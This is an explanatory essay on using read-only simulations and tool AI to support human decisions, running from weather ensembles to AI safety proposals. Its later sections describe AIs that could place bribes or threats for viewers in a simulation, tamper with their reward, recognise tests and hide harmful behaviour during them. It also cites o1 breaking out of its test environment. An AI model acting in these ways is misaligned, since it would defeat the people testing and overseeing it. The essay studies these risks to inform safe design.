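# Read-only simulations of possible futures as an aid to human decisions: designs and risks

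## What it means to inspect a simulated future

A read-only simulation is one that people can inspect but that cannot directly change anything outside itself. Weather centres have used something similar for decades. A computer calculates how a storm may develop, forecasters study the result, and local officials decide whether to evacuate the coast. Some researchers and forum writers propose using AI in the same way for much broader questions. The AI would show people simulated futures, each a possible course of events that a model computes from a given starting state and choice. People would take every action in the real world themselves.

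The proposal is an alternative to AI agents. An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal. To choose well, it usually needs a world model, which predicts how a situation will develop, including how it responds to an action. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015), a book on the mathematics of AI design, uses Google's self-driving car as an example. The car's sensors catalogue the roads, signs, cyclists and pedestrians nearby, and its software matches them to a stored map, then uses this information to plan a route and drive it. The catalogue and the map are part of the world model, while the planning and driving make the car an agent. If an engineer disconnected the steering and added a screen showing the passenger how each route would turn out, the car would still have a world model but would no longer be an agent.

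Like a read-only simulation, an oracle, an AI system that may only answer questions, leaves action to people. Asked about a storm, an oracle might return a single number. A simulation lets its viewer, the person who inspects it to make a decision, see the courses of events behind that number. In practice the distinction is not sharp, because most simulations end in a summary screen, which resembles an oracle's answer.

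Engineers also build simulated worlds to test AI systems, observing a system inside one before they trust it with anything real. Hibbard devotes a chapter to such testing. A simulation for decision makers instead models the likely course of the real world, to help a person make a choice.

### From question to decision

The process begins with a question, such as whether a town should evacuate before a storm or whether a ministry should raise a tax. Someone then has to assemble a description of the present as the model's starting point. For weather, this means combining satellite, balloon and surface measurements into one best estimate of the atmosphere. For a tax, it would mean gathering data on incomes, prices, debts and many of people's intentions, much of which nobody has measured. The operator then runs the world model once for each option to compute what follows.

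One run per option would give the viewer too little information, because the snapshot always contains errors, small errors grow, and some events depend on chance. The operator therefore runs the model many times, from slightly different starting points or with different random draws, and estimates probabilities from the spread of results. These runs together are called an ensemble. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has used ensembles for more than thirty years.

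A global ensemble holds dozens of quantities for hundreds of thousands of places, every six hours for two weeks, in each of fifty runs. Nobody can read all of that raw output, so someone has to decide what to display. ECMWF, for example, offers map layers that reduce the whole ensemble to the probability that a hurricane or tropical storm will strike.

Last, the viewer compares the options and decides, which requires a display the viewer can understand. Hibbard doubts that this will always be possible. He imagines a company whose server learns how billions of customers influence one another. The resulting model is too intricate for any human mind, so the server cannot explain its findings to the chief executive and wait for a decision. The executive gives up and tells the server to maximise profits, which turns the model into an agent.

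### What the restriction removes

A simulation produces a display, which influences a viewer's decision, which in turn affects the world. An agent's computation can also affect the world directly, through a motor, a network connection, a bank account, or a command that another program executes. Making a simulation read-only means removing this direct link. The other links must remain, because a simulation that changed nothing in the viewer's mind would be useless.

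Simulations are usually isolated in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to keep what runs inside it from affecting anything outside. A sandbox typically gives a program its own memory and storage and denies it network access, but it doesn't control what happens to the program's output afterward. Suppose the town owns a flood barrier and wires it to close by itself whenever more than five runs in fifty show a flood. The forecasting model hasn't changed and may still be in the same sandbox, but the town now has a very simple agent. Whether a simulation is read-only therefore depends on how its output is used. A duty officer who closes the barrier every time the screen turns red, without looking further, has almost the same effect as the automatic connection.

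### A town, a storm and fifty runs

Suppose a storm is a few days away from a town. If the residents evacuate, the town loses 1 unit whatever the storm does. If they stay and the flood comes, the town loses 10 units.

| | Flood | No flood |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuate | 1 | 1 |
| Stay | 10 | 0 |

The forecast centre runs an ensemble of 50 simulations, and 8 of them show a flood, so the probability of a flood is 8/50, or 0.16. The expected loss is 0.16 × 10 = 1.6 units from staying and 1 unit from leaving, so the town evacuates.

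Meteorologists call the general rule the cost-loss rule. If *p* is the probability of the event, *C* the cost of the precaution and *L* the loss it prevents, doing nothing costs *pL* on average. The precaution is therefore worth taking when *pL* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*L*. For the town the threshold is 1/10, so the precaution is worth taking if more than five runs in fifty show a flood. Palmer and Richardson (2014) use the same ratio in *Decisions, decisions…!*. The threshold depends on the user's costs and losses, not on the forecast. A factory for which shutting down costs half as much as a flood has a threshold of 1/2, so it should keep working at the same forecast probability of 0.16.

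Of the 50 runs, 42 stay dry, so a centre that computed only one would most likely have reported no flood. ECMWF's *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts* gives as the main argument for ensembles that a user with a single forecast can act when it shows bad weather but cannot tell how large the risk is when it does not.

The arithmetic assumes that evacuation prevents the entire loss, and that when 16 per cent of the runs show a flood, one follows 16 per cent of the time. Fifty runs are also a small sample. If the runs were independent draws, the standard error would be the square root of 0.16 × 0.84 / 50, or about 0.05, so the estimate is only a little more than one standard error above the threshold of 0.1. With 1,000 runs, the standard error would fall to about 0.01. The town should act on its best estimate in either case, but with fifty runs it can be less sure that the probability of a flood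 is above the threshold.

In 100 such storms, evacuating every time would cost the town 100 units and never evacuating would cost 160, but 84 of the 100 evacuations would be unnecessary. After so many false alarms, residents may stop leaving. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes*, a study of cities exposed to natural hazards, adds a penalty for this loss of trust to the cost-loss calculation, and another for losses that compound when one event follows another.

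Weather suits the method because the storm does not react to the forecast or the evacuation. A single ensemble therefore works for both of the town's options, and only the consequences differ. The number of people harmed does depend on the forecast, because people who read it may leave. A forecast of what people will do can also alter the outcome it describes. A ministry simulating a new tax would face that difficulty at every step and would also have to simulate the population.

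### AI ensembles in daily use

Until recently, ensembles came from programs that solve the equations of atmospheric physics on supercomputers. On 1 July 2025, ECMWF put its first AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, into operation alongside its physics-based one (ECMWF, 2025). AIFS ENS makes a forecast more than ten times faster than the physics-based ensemble and uses about a thousandth of the energy. It still depends on the older methods for the snapshot of the atmosphere it starts from, and its grid is coarser, with points about 31 km apart compared with 9 km in the physics-based ensemble.

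ECMWF's *AIFS ENS v2* (2026) describes the version that took over on 12 May 2026. It produces 51 forecasts four times a day, each reaching 15 days ahead, and now includes tropical cyclone tracks. ECMWF trained it first on a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2022, then on more recent records from its own operations. The model learned to predict the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead, and it makes a 15-day forecast in sixty of these steps, each starting from the result of the previous one. Its inputs are quantities such as wind, temperature, humidity and soil moisture, together with geography and the time of year. None of them represents a human choice, so it is a world model only in the limited sense that it predicts a world the town cannot influence.

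The members of the ensemble differ because the operators start them from slightly different estimates of the present, as ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS* explains, and because the model adds random noise while it computes.

ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* puts the errors of its AI forecasts 5 to 15 per cent below those of the physics model for most variables. The AI system was also much better at predicting where cyclones go, but it tended to make them too weak. In *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) found that wind speeds in ECMWF's single AI forecast were almost 29 knots (54 km/h) too low on average for the storms of 2025. A second model, which learned the typical errors of the first, cut this to about 2 knots. The team has not yet trained the correction on the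 ensemble.

This flaw matters more to the town than the sample size. If all fifty runs make the storm too weak, eight floods in fifty is probably an undercount, and a thousand runs with the same flaw would make the estimate more precise without correcting the undercount.

Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that the company now computes 1,000 scenarios for each cyclone, up from 50 the year before, to catch rare events such as a storm that suddenly strengthens. In tests on cyclones from 2023 and 2024, Google's three-day forecasts were about as good as other models' two-day forecasts. WeatherNext 3, a newer general model, followed on 3 September 2026. According to Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026), it takes in live satellite images and issues a fresh forecast every hour, with detail down to 5 km for some variables.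 Google's *WeatherNext, our most advanced AI for weather* reports that its ensemble has 64 members.

These are the developer's own accounts. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, gives figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center, for the season up to 6 September 2026. Google's model predicted storm tracks better than every other publicly available model, and better than the Center's official forecast, by as much as 30 per cent at five days. On storm strength, it did only about as well as the official forecast. Google DeepMind lists a James Franklin as a co-author of its cyclone paper, so this check may not be fully independent.

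The Center's forecasters still make the decision. Google DeepMind credits its model with helping them predict the sudden strengthening of Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in 2025. The Center's director, Michael Brennan, said his forecasters remained more accurate than the AI as the storm approached, according to WLRN's *Hurricane season arrives with new forecast tools, ongoing worries about research cuts* (2026). Both statements can be true, because the forecasters used the AI models as one kind of guidance among several. Wallace Hogsett, a science officer at the Center's parent agency, argues in WLRN's *How AI technology is impacting hurricane forecasting* (2026) that without experts to weigh the models and issue one coherent message, lives and property would be at greater risk.

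Lowry gives an example of what those experts add. Models can swing from one run to the next, and Google's did so at first for Hurricane Lowell near Hawaii in September 2026, although its average error was the lowest of all. The Center's forecasters move their track gradually and knowingly give up some accuracy, because an official who must order an evacuation can do little with a forecast that changes direction every six hours. So even here, the town sees the forecasters' version of the simulation rather than the simulation itself.

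### Beyond the weather

Weather forecasters, unlike most others who make predictions, can also check every 15-day forecast against the actual weather 15 days later. They have many past cases to learn from as well. Google DeepMind could train its cyclone model on records of nearly 5,000 storms, but nobody has records of that many comparable wars or currency reforms. The wider debate is about whether to use simulation for questions about events like these.

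Some forum writers want developers to build simulated worlds for people to explore instead of AI agents, so that only humans act. In a stricter design, people can look at a simulation only after it has finished, so nothing inside can respond to them. Some AI researchers propose building systems that explain and predict the world but have no goals of their own, leaving action to people. Critics answer that even an isolated simulation affects the world, because it changes what its viewers do.

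## The case for simulated worlds in place of AI agents

The boldest version of the proposal comes from a forum writer who posts as "ank" and, more recently, as M. G. Usk. In a series of posts from 2025 on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, two sites that host much of the debate about AI risk, ank argues that people should remain the only agents and that AI should be a place they explore. The first post is now titled *Effective Utopia & Startup Ways There*.

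Ank compares a superintelligent agent, one far more capable than any person, to a president who grows more cunning every year and turns elections into a sham to stay in office. A better president would accept replacement at any moment and would only advise, with no power over laws, courts or the executive. This adviser would create sandboxed simulations of many possible worlds, past and future, which would at first be what ank calls "read-only".

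The simulated worlds would be read-only at first. Later, people would enter them through brain-computer interfaces, change them, live in them for as long as they liked and copy out whatever they wanted to keep. People could then alter the simulation, but it still could not directly alter the real world.

### A record that people move through

Ank calls the design static place AI and explains it with long-exposure photographs, in which a year of traffic appears as streaks of light. Similarly, a program could save every moment of a simulated world as a three-dimensional scene and stack the scenes in order. The stack records all the movement in that world but stays still, and a viewer sees motion by passing from one scene to the next. Many worlds seen together look hazy, but one becomes sharp when the viewer concentrates on it.

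People could add to this record but not delete from it, because ank treats reversibility as the highest ethical standard. For AI systems that are not static, ank proposes giving every citizen a button. If about half the voters pressed it, engineers would switch the system off or rebuild it. ank also proposes at least one holiday a year without AI, to test whether society could still manage. Voters would set the rules through many short proposals, and ank expects 80 to 99 per cent of voters to agree on some of these.

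The proposal measures freedom by the number of futures each person can still reach. Ank wants the human total to grow faster than the total for AI agents, and illustrates the danger with a toy model. The model is a row of living cells, each of which can do nothing, spread left, spread right or spread both ways. If two cells try to take the same place, that place goes dead. In the run that ank shows, a green line of cells representing an AI agent passes through a gap in the middle, and every human line has died out by 2030. The model illustrates ank's worry but is not evidence for it, because its rules assume that every agent competes for the same space.

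### Why a static object is easy to correct

An agent with a goal usually has a reason to resist correction, because it will achieve less of that goal if someone changes the goal or switches the agent off. A static record has no goal and takes no actions, so it cannot resist. If a map shows a bridge in the wrong place, the cartographer can simply redraw it. This is ank's strongest argument, and it is sound, though mostly because it follows from the meaning of "static".

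Ank's case also rests on an imbalance between AI agents and people. The agents learn from much of what people have written and act online at great speed, while people can barely see inside the models. Opening the models to inspection would reduce this imbalance, regardless of the merits of the rest of the plan.

Much of the rest of the post is assertion. Ank calls static things "math-proven safe" but supports this with photographs and analogies, such as a mountain from which a climber can see every way down, and refers readers to a 2026 preprint under the name Usk for a formal treatment. Ank also asserts that a static place would provide everything a superintelligent agent could, and that such an agent would have to build the place anyway. The post claims that humanity is already 10 to 50 per cent of the way to a world in which AI agents have more freedom than people, but ank calls this figure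 a "wild guess".

Reversibility is also less useful than it seems. In the storm example, the town could replay a simulated flood as often as it liked, but it could not undo a real decision to stay.

### Computing the record

The argument about correction applies only once something has produced a finished record. Ank offers language models as an example of static intelligence, describing a model as a fixed collection of words and vectors that processors set in motion by computing a path through it. Ank would let people walk the path themselves in a kind of video game. A player standing beside a monkey would see chewing lips close by, then a banana, with an apple farther off and an old tyre on the horizon. The player would compose a sentence by choosing where to step.

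The distances in ank's game would not be fixed, even though the numbers stored in a language model are, because the model calculates the likely next words afresh from the whole text so far. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10<sup>47</sup> different ten-word openings, which is too many to store all the answers in advance, so the game would have to run the model at every step.

Simulated worlds need the same kind of computation. Ank accepts that an exact simulation of the universe could run no faster than the universe, so a viewer would wait 14 billion years for it to reach the present. A useful simulation must therefore simplify, and a person or program has to decide what to leave out. A program also has to calculate each moment from the last. Ank would like to replace large numbers of processors with hard drives, but the drives can only store what processors have already computed.

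ECMWF's AI ensemble stops at the end of its forecast, so there is no reason to worry about its goals. Ank prefers simple, understandable algorithms like those that run open-world computer games. These are harmless, but they cannot forecast how a country would respond to a new tax. A system that could make such a forecast might have to plan its own research and write its own software, and would then closely resemble the kind of agent ank wants to avoid.

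### Tool AI

Thirteen years earlier, Holden Karnofsky made a more modest and much more widely discussed proposal. He was co-executive director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and was assessing the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he described as a computer vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way. The institute wanted to work out how to give an AGI goals in harmony with human ones. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent if the institute ever switched on such an agent, even after 100 experts had checked the design. He argued that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

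Karnofsky thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. His example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can change the settings and look at another. In his analysis, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action scores highest on some measure, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool summarises the calculation for the user, including the action's likely consequences and the other options that scored well. For the town facing the storm, a tool would display the expected losses from staying and from leaving, without acting on either.

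If programmers can separate the two steps, they can write instructions for display and leave out those for execution. Karnofsky believed that most existing software already allows this. He thought a tool might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect it to deceive the user, because it would have no overall aim that deception could serve.

Karnofsky answered three objections in advance. The first was that self-improvement would turn a tool into an agent. He replied that a tool could go through a set number of rounds of improvement and still be a tool, only a better one. The second concerned tools that needed more data. Such a tool, he argued, could identify the data and leave people to collect them, at least until they had tested safer ways to automate the job. The third was that people would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals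 did. Karnofsky replied that anyone so reckless would be unlikely to delay the project to apply the institute's safety theory, so the remedy was security measures against launching unsafe agents.

The best-known answer is *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* by the institute's Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012). He allowed that a system that makes plans, answers questions and never modifies itself might turn out to be the best design, but he objected that it sounds simple only in English. Karnofsky had once sketched a program that runs through all possible actions and reports the best one. Yudkowsky pointed out that even Google Maps does not check every possible route. Route planners use search methods that skip most of the possibilities, and the faster methods return a route that is only close to the best.

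Solving hard problems depends mostly on shortcuts. Counting the moves in a given solution to a Rubik's Cube is easy, but by Yudkowsky's account researchers took thirty years to produce an algorithm that solves every position in at most 20 moves. They had to do original mathematics and write new programs. A tool that improved on humanity's best solutions would have to do the same, which would make it much more powerful and less predictable than a map.

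Displaying the plan is also difficult. The chess computer Deep Blue could justify a move only by producing a tree of billions of positions. If engineers require a plan that the user can understand, the program has to predict what the user will believe after each possible explanation and choose an explanation on that basis. The program is then optimising the user's beliefs as well as the route.

Karnofsky's argument does not require an exhaustive search, so Yudkowsky's first point does not refute it. A route planner that skips most routes is still a tool. Yudkowsky's point about explanations is more serious because it concerns the step that was supposed to make the tool safe.

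### A billion futures

Ank's viewer has the route planner's problem on a larger scale. Suppose a government wants to look ahead over thirty yes-or-no decisions. Each decision doubles the number of possible futures, so there are 2<sup>30</sup>, or about 1.07 billion. A person who viewed one per minute and never slept would need about 2,040 years to view them all.

| Yes-or-no decisions | Futures | Viewing time at one minute each |
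|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | about 4 hours |
| 16 | 65,536 | about 46 days |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 2 years |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | about 2,040 years |

These figures assume one run per future. With fifty runs for each, the viewing time rises to about 102,000 years. A million citizens could divide up the original billion futures, at one run each, and finish in about 18 hours per person, which would suit ank's democratic ideals. But ten more decisions would raise that to about two years per person, and someone would still have to combine a million reports.

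Something must therefore select what people see. The simplest selector is a random draw, which is not an agent. It gives a fair picture of the average future but is poor at finding rare ones. If one future in a million is outstandingly good, someone who watches 480 random futures in an eight-hour day has about one chance in 2,000 of seeing one.

A viewer could instead walk through the tree and choose a branch at each fork. With a one-minute preview of each branch, thirty forks take only an hour. But each preview at the first fork has to represent more than 500 million futures in one minute, so making the preview becomes the difficult part. Ank's hazy overview has the same weakness, because some program must determine how to blend the worlds.

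Another possibility is a filter. The viewer asks for the futures with the fewest flooded houses, and the program scores them all and displays the top ten. If scoring takes a thousandth of a second per future, one computer finishes in about 12 days. This is Karnofsky's tool, and it is not an agent in the usual sense, because it does not choose its output to affect the viewer or anything else outside the calculation. The choice of measure still matters a great deal, because the filter might rank first a future in which the town has bankrupted itself building walls.

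The selector becomes an agent if it learns from the viewers, for example if engineers reward it whenever people keep watching or accept the option at the top of the list. Its actions are then the displays it chooses, and its goal is to get viewers to behave in a certain way. Even if it controls only the screen, it could learn to mislead people by what it leaves out. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives the example of a similar change at YouTube, which replaced a system that predicted the next video with one that uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions work best.

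So static place AI does not need an agent to select futures, provided that its designers keep viewers' reactions out of the selector's score. The designers would be under pressure to include those reactions, because user feedback makes the results more relevant.

### Whether tools can compete

Branwen expects such pressure to prevail almost everywhere, partly for economic reasons. If people account for a fraction *h* of the time a process takes, even an infinitely fast AI can speed the process up by a factor of at most 1/*h*. If a human supervisor takes up half the time for each decision at a trading firm, AI can at most double the firm's trading speed, while a rival without a supervisor can exceed that limit. In chess contests between teams of people and computers, the players at first chose most of the moves themselves and later picked among the computer's suggestions. From around 2007,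 according to Branwen, human errors such as clicking on the wrong square increasingly decided who won.

Branwen's military example is drones. The Pentagon had insisted that a person would always make the decision, but by 2019 its papers had begun to discuss autonomous weapons that people would only audit afterwards.

The economic argument for AI agents is strongest where decisions take a fraction of a second. A town with three days before a storm loses little if forecasters spend an hour studying the simulations, and a ministry that spends a year preparing a tax also has time to study them. People most often propose simulated futures for slow, important decisions like these.

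Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can always choose only to communicate, as a tool does, and it can do better where other actions help. It should therefore at least match a tool, assuming that it has enough data to learn when acting is useful. Agents can also choose what to learn from. A robot arm that moves at random will probably never grip anything, so a record of its movements contains no successes to study, whereas an agent can try its most promising movement, see what happens and improve on it. The Go program AlphaGo reached professional level by first learning to predict the moves of human players, but became superhuman only after playing against itself.

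Defenders of tools can answer the AlphaGo example by pointing out that the program played those games on a simulated board, so a ban on acting in the real world would not have hindered it. Many of Branwen's other examples, such as choosing which part of an image to examine or which training examples to use next, also happen inside the computer and require no bank account or network connection. The reply is weaker where no accurate simulation exists. Go is easy to simulate because its rules fit on a page, but an AI learning how voters react to a tax would have no accurate copy of the voters to practice on.

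Some defenders concede that companies will build useful agents, but expect agents and predictive models to specialise. Very large models trained to predict fixed data would provide most of the intelligence, and agents would call on them when needed. Branwen's reading list includes Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which Branwen summarises as arguing that tools for narrow fields will win economically despite the benefits of agency.

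The forum post *Tools want to become agents* describes a temptation that would arise even without competitors. If someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available, the most effective resource may be the AI itself, so the best plan may be to let it act. The most attractive futures a simulator shows could therefore be those in which people have connected it to the outside world. Hibbard's chief executive told the company's server to maximise profits without being shown any such future.

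The evidence since 2012 on whether AI would develop as tools or agents is mixed. In *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, an EA Forum discussion from about 2023, one commenter judged the dispute a draw, because AI had become far more general than supporters of tools expected but remained "extremely non-agentic". Another thought the industry was heading for agents by default, and said they would admit to being very wrong if the best systems were still basically autocomplete five years later.

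That admission now looks unlikely. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AI companies are deliberately building agents because their users want them. It adds that training for effectiveness tends to make models behave more like agents anyway, and cites OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. This supports Branwen's forecast about what companies would build, but it does not settle Karnofsky's main claim that tools would have been safer.

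The defenders' remaining answer is that governments would have to restrict agents if the market favours them. Ank suggests an international ban on AI agents above a certain level of autonomy, with an exception for tools and static places, and compares it to the ban on chemical weapons. Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), likewise wants humanity to "close the gates" to AGI and superintelligence and build something else instead. A ban like ank's would need a workable test for telling a tool from an agent, which could be hard to devise. For example, an inspector who saw only the screen could not tell whether the selector ranked futures by the number of flooded houses or by what kept the minister watching.

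## The case for viewing simulations only after they have finished

A program that chooses what viewers see may learn to influence them if it learns from their reactions. A simulation that contains an advanced AI poses a similar danger, because the AI could place a message to the viewers in the scene. Hibbard proposes that nobody should look until the simulation has ended. This rule is part of what he calls a decision support system, which would test a proposed AI before anyone used it in the real world.

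Hibbard's background is in scientific visualisation. He is an emeritus scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison and the principal author of Vis5D, according to *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, an interview from the AI safety institute MIRI. Vis5D lets scientists explore weather simulations in three dimensions and over time, and Hibbard's system would offer a similar view of a simulated society.

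Suppose the town facing the storm wants an AI to run its flood defences, with the goal of minimising the number of flooded houses. Before connecting the AI to anything, the town could use Hibbard's system to see what the AI would try to do.

### Learning about the world without acting in it

The first component is a learner that only observes. To predict how people respond to an AI, it needs records of AIs acting, but letting it experiment on people would be risky. Hibbard instead has many simpler AI assistants interact with people. Each assistant talks to one person and never to another assistant, so none can form a picture of society as a whole. The learner observes the assistants, the people and their surroundings for a set period, then outputs a single model of the world.

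The learner chooses the model by the following rule, which is equation 9.1 in Hibbard's book (the notation here is simpler than his):

*m* = the program *q* with the highest value of *P*(*h*<sub>now</sub> | *q*) × *ρ*(*q*)  (9.1)

*h*<sub>now</sub> is the recorded history of actions and observations up to the present, *q* is any program that might describe the world, and *m* is the winning program. *P*(*h*<sub>now</sub> | *q*) is the probability that *q* would have produced the recorded observations, given the recorded actions. The last term, *ρ*(*q*), is the weight *q* has before the learner receives any data. Hibbard's 2012 paper *Decision Support for Safe AI Design*, which first described the system, sets this weight at 4 to the power of minus the program's length in bits. Each extra bit divides the weight by four, which favours simple explanations.

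The paper gives the example of a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. It would produce the record 1, 0, 1 with probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128, while a fair coin would produce it with probability 0.125. If the first program is one bit longer than the coin program, the coin program ranks higher, because a 2 per cent advantage cannot make up for the longer program's lower prior weight. After ten observations, eight of them 1, the longer program ranks higher, because it is almost seven times as likely as the coin to produce the record.

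Hibbard also proves that the learner will report its model accurately. Its score depends only on the candidate program and the recorded history, which ends before the learner reports anything, so a false report could not raise the score. The learner does not predict what people will do with the model, either. The proof applies to a program that performs this calculation once. If the learner kept collecting data after its first report, the report could influence the later history and therefore the later scores.

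Once the learner has chosen *m*, the model gives a probability to every possible history *h*, including those that continue into the future:

*P<sub>m</sub>*(*h*) = *P*(*h* | *m*)  (9.2)

### Running the proposed AI

The operator now places the proposed AI inside the model. The AI is a rule, *π*, that takes the history so far and returns an action. The model answers each action with an observation:

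*a* = *π*(*h*)  (9.3)

*o* occurs with probability *P<sub>m</sub>*(*o* | *h*, *a*)  (9.4)

In the town's case, *a* might be an order to close a road, and *o* might be a camera image of the traffic an hour later. The computer adds both to the history and repeats the two steps until it reaches a fixed end date. The completed history, *h*<sub>end</sub>, contains only what the AI did and observed. For the viewers, the system also needs the rest of the simulated world, including streets that no camera covered:

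*z* occurs with probability *P*(*z* | *h*<sub>end</sub>, *m*)  (9.5)

The symbol *z* stands for the sequence of the model's internal states from beginning to end. In practice the computer would save these states as it ran.

Because equation 9.4 introduces chance, the operator would compute an ensemble of runs, all with the same end date. People would open the results only after every run had finished. They would pan and zoom over a map like the one in Google Earth and move along a timeline from the present to the end date. Icons would mark the people and objects that the software recognised. Viewers could also compare several runs side by side, with every panel showing the same place at the same moment, and have the software calculate figures such as average wealth or health for each run.

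The town's viewers might move to the end date and find that no houses had flooded, because the AI had demolished every house near the river. They could see that the goal needed rewriting without believing that this would really happen. Hibbard claims only that the system shows the worlds an AI would steer towards by its own predictions, which may be wrong.

In the 2012 version this claim holds by construction, because the AI plans with the same model that runs the simulated world. The book allows any rule for choosing actions, so an AI could plan with a different model and get results it did not predict. Using a shared model also hides the model's errors. If every simulated resident obeys an evacuation order, the AI's plan works in every run, and viewers learn nothing about the real residents who would stay at home. The system is therefore better at exposing a bad goal than at predicting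 consequences. A ministry could use the same equations to compare taxes by replacing the AI with a fixed tax policy, but it would then need a level of accuracy that Hibbard does not claim.

The design is also a set of definitions rather than a working program. Hibbard proves that a computer could find *m* in finite time, but leaves it to others to develop versions that a real computer could run.

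### The two safety conditions

The records used to build the model may show that people test AIs in simulations, so the tested AI could work out that it is in one. Both of Hibbard's conditions are meant to make this discovery harmless.

The first condition is that the AI's goal refers only to the simulated world. An AI with the goal of protecting the real town could gain by manipulating the viewers, or by behaving well until they released it. If its goal concerns only simulated houses, being released has no value in itself.

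Such an AI would still have one reason to address the viewers, because they control the computer. Hibbard imagines it offering them a bribe. A simulated billboard might promise to make a viewer rich in the real world if they connected the AI to the internet and edited the simulation so that no house flooded. The second condition therefore requires the run to finish before anyone sees it.

Suppose sending the message lowers the AI's score by *c* points and has a probability *p* of winning help worth *B* points. Sending it raises the AI's expected score if *pB* > *c*. If people see the message only after the run is over, they can no longer add to the score, so *p* is zero and the AI has no motive to send it. The same is true of a threat. The AI could still send a message, and if *c* were zero its score would be the same either way, so a finished run could still contain one.

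Hibbard's 2012 paper adds that the AI's score must ignore everything after the end date, because otherwise the AI might care about what the viewers did next. However, the cut-off distorts the last part of the run, because an AI that ignores everything after 2056 has no reason to repair a sea wall in 2055. Hibbard proposes setting the end date later than the period of interest. How much later depends on how strongly the AI discounts the future. If each year counts for 90 per cent as much as the year before, an end date two years ahead removes 81 per cent of the weight the AI would otherwise give to the future, and one twenty years ahead removes 12 per cent.

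### Confining a goal to the simulation

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) use the same timing for a different design. Their AI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator and tries to maximise its reward for the current session only. Opening the door ends the session, so the AI's rewards are settled before it can affect anything outside. They found that this arrangement is not enough by itself.

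This approach works only if the AI believes that influencing the viewers is useless. Hibbard expects the tested AI to learn from its model that people will view the simulation only after it ends. But if the records it learns from mostly described teams who watched their tests live, the best-fitting model might predict a live audience. The AI would then have a reason to send its message, even though the message could not work.

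The other difficulty is that the AI might take its reward to be either the operator's judgement or the number that the computer stores. Both interpretations fit the past equally well as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. If the AI took the stored number to be its reward, it could gain by tricking the operator into starting something in the outside world that later altered that number. The same ambiguity affects Hibbard's first condition, because "few flooded houses in the simulation" could also mean a low number in a real computer's memory.

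Cohen and colleagues respond by penalising any world model that needs a lot of memory during a session. They assume that a model which tracks the outside world as well as the room needs more memory. Given that assumption, they prove that with a severe enough penalty the AI will probably settle on harmless models eventually. They do not establish how long this takes, and their algorithm is far too demanding to run.

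The first condition is even harder to meet with trained systems. Hibbard's AI has an explicit utility function, a formula that scores each history, so a designer can write it in terms of simulated histories. An AI built on a language model has no such formula. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model behaves as its developers want, and whatever goals result are spread through those numbers. The same network would run in the test and in the town, and training may not have determined whether its goals concern simulated houses or real ones.

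Even if engineers could confine the goal, the town would eventually want an AI that protects real houses. The engineers would have to change the goal after the test, so the town would be using a system that nobody had tested in its final form. In Hibbard's mathematics, the change is only a relabelling, because every simulated observation and action has exactly one real counterpart. Nobody knows how to make such a clean substitution in a trained network.

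The second condition gives little protection if the first one fails. An AI that cares about real houses wants the viewers to release it, and they decide whether to do so after the run. A recording can influence that decision as well as a live broadcast could, so the AI has a reason to behave well throughout.

### When the AI recognises the test

Such behaviour requires the AI to tell a test from real use, and current models can often do so. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 language models could tell which of 746 records came from tests and which from real use. The score was the chance that a model would rate a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three leading companies did better than its predecessors. A similar study in 2025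 found scores of up to 0.83 overall, and up to 0.95 on tasks in which the model acted as an agent.

Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit, because they asked the models directly. Unprompted, a model might never consider whether it is being tested, or might not act on its conclusion. There is some evidence on both points. In 2025 Apollo Research found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised the possibility of a test in up to a third of the runs in some experiments. It often identified the test's exact purpose, according to *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025). When other teams altered the internal signals associated with recognising a test, the models' behaviour on safety questions changed.

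None of these experiments used a simulated society. A model of a whole town would probably be easier to recognise than a transcript, because it would have to leave out so much.

A clean run, in which an AI does nothing harmful, is weaker evidence of safety if the AI can recognise that it is in a simulation. Suppose one proposed AI in ten is harmful. If harmful AIs always misbehaved in simulations, one clean run would prove that an AI was safe. If they hid their behaviour in 80 per cent of runs, the probability that an AI was harmful after one clean run would be 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.9), or about 8 per cent, only slightly below the original 10 per cent. Ten clean runs would lower it to about 1 per cent if whether a harmful AI hid was independent from run to run. But if 80 per cent of harmful AIs always hid and the rest never did, the probability would stay at about 8 per cent after any number of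 further clean runs. Bad behaviour is also harder to interpret, since a model may misbehave because it has noticed that nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

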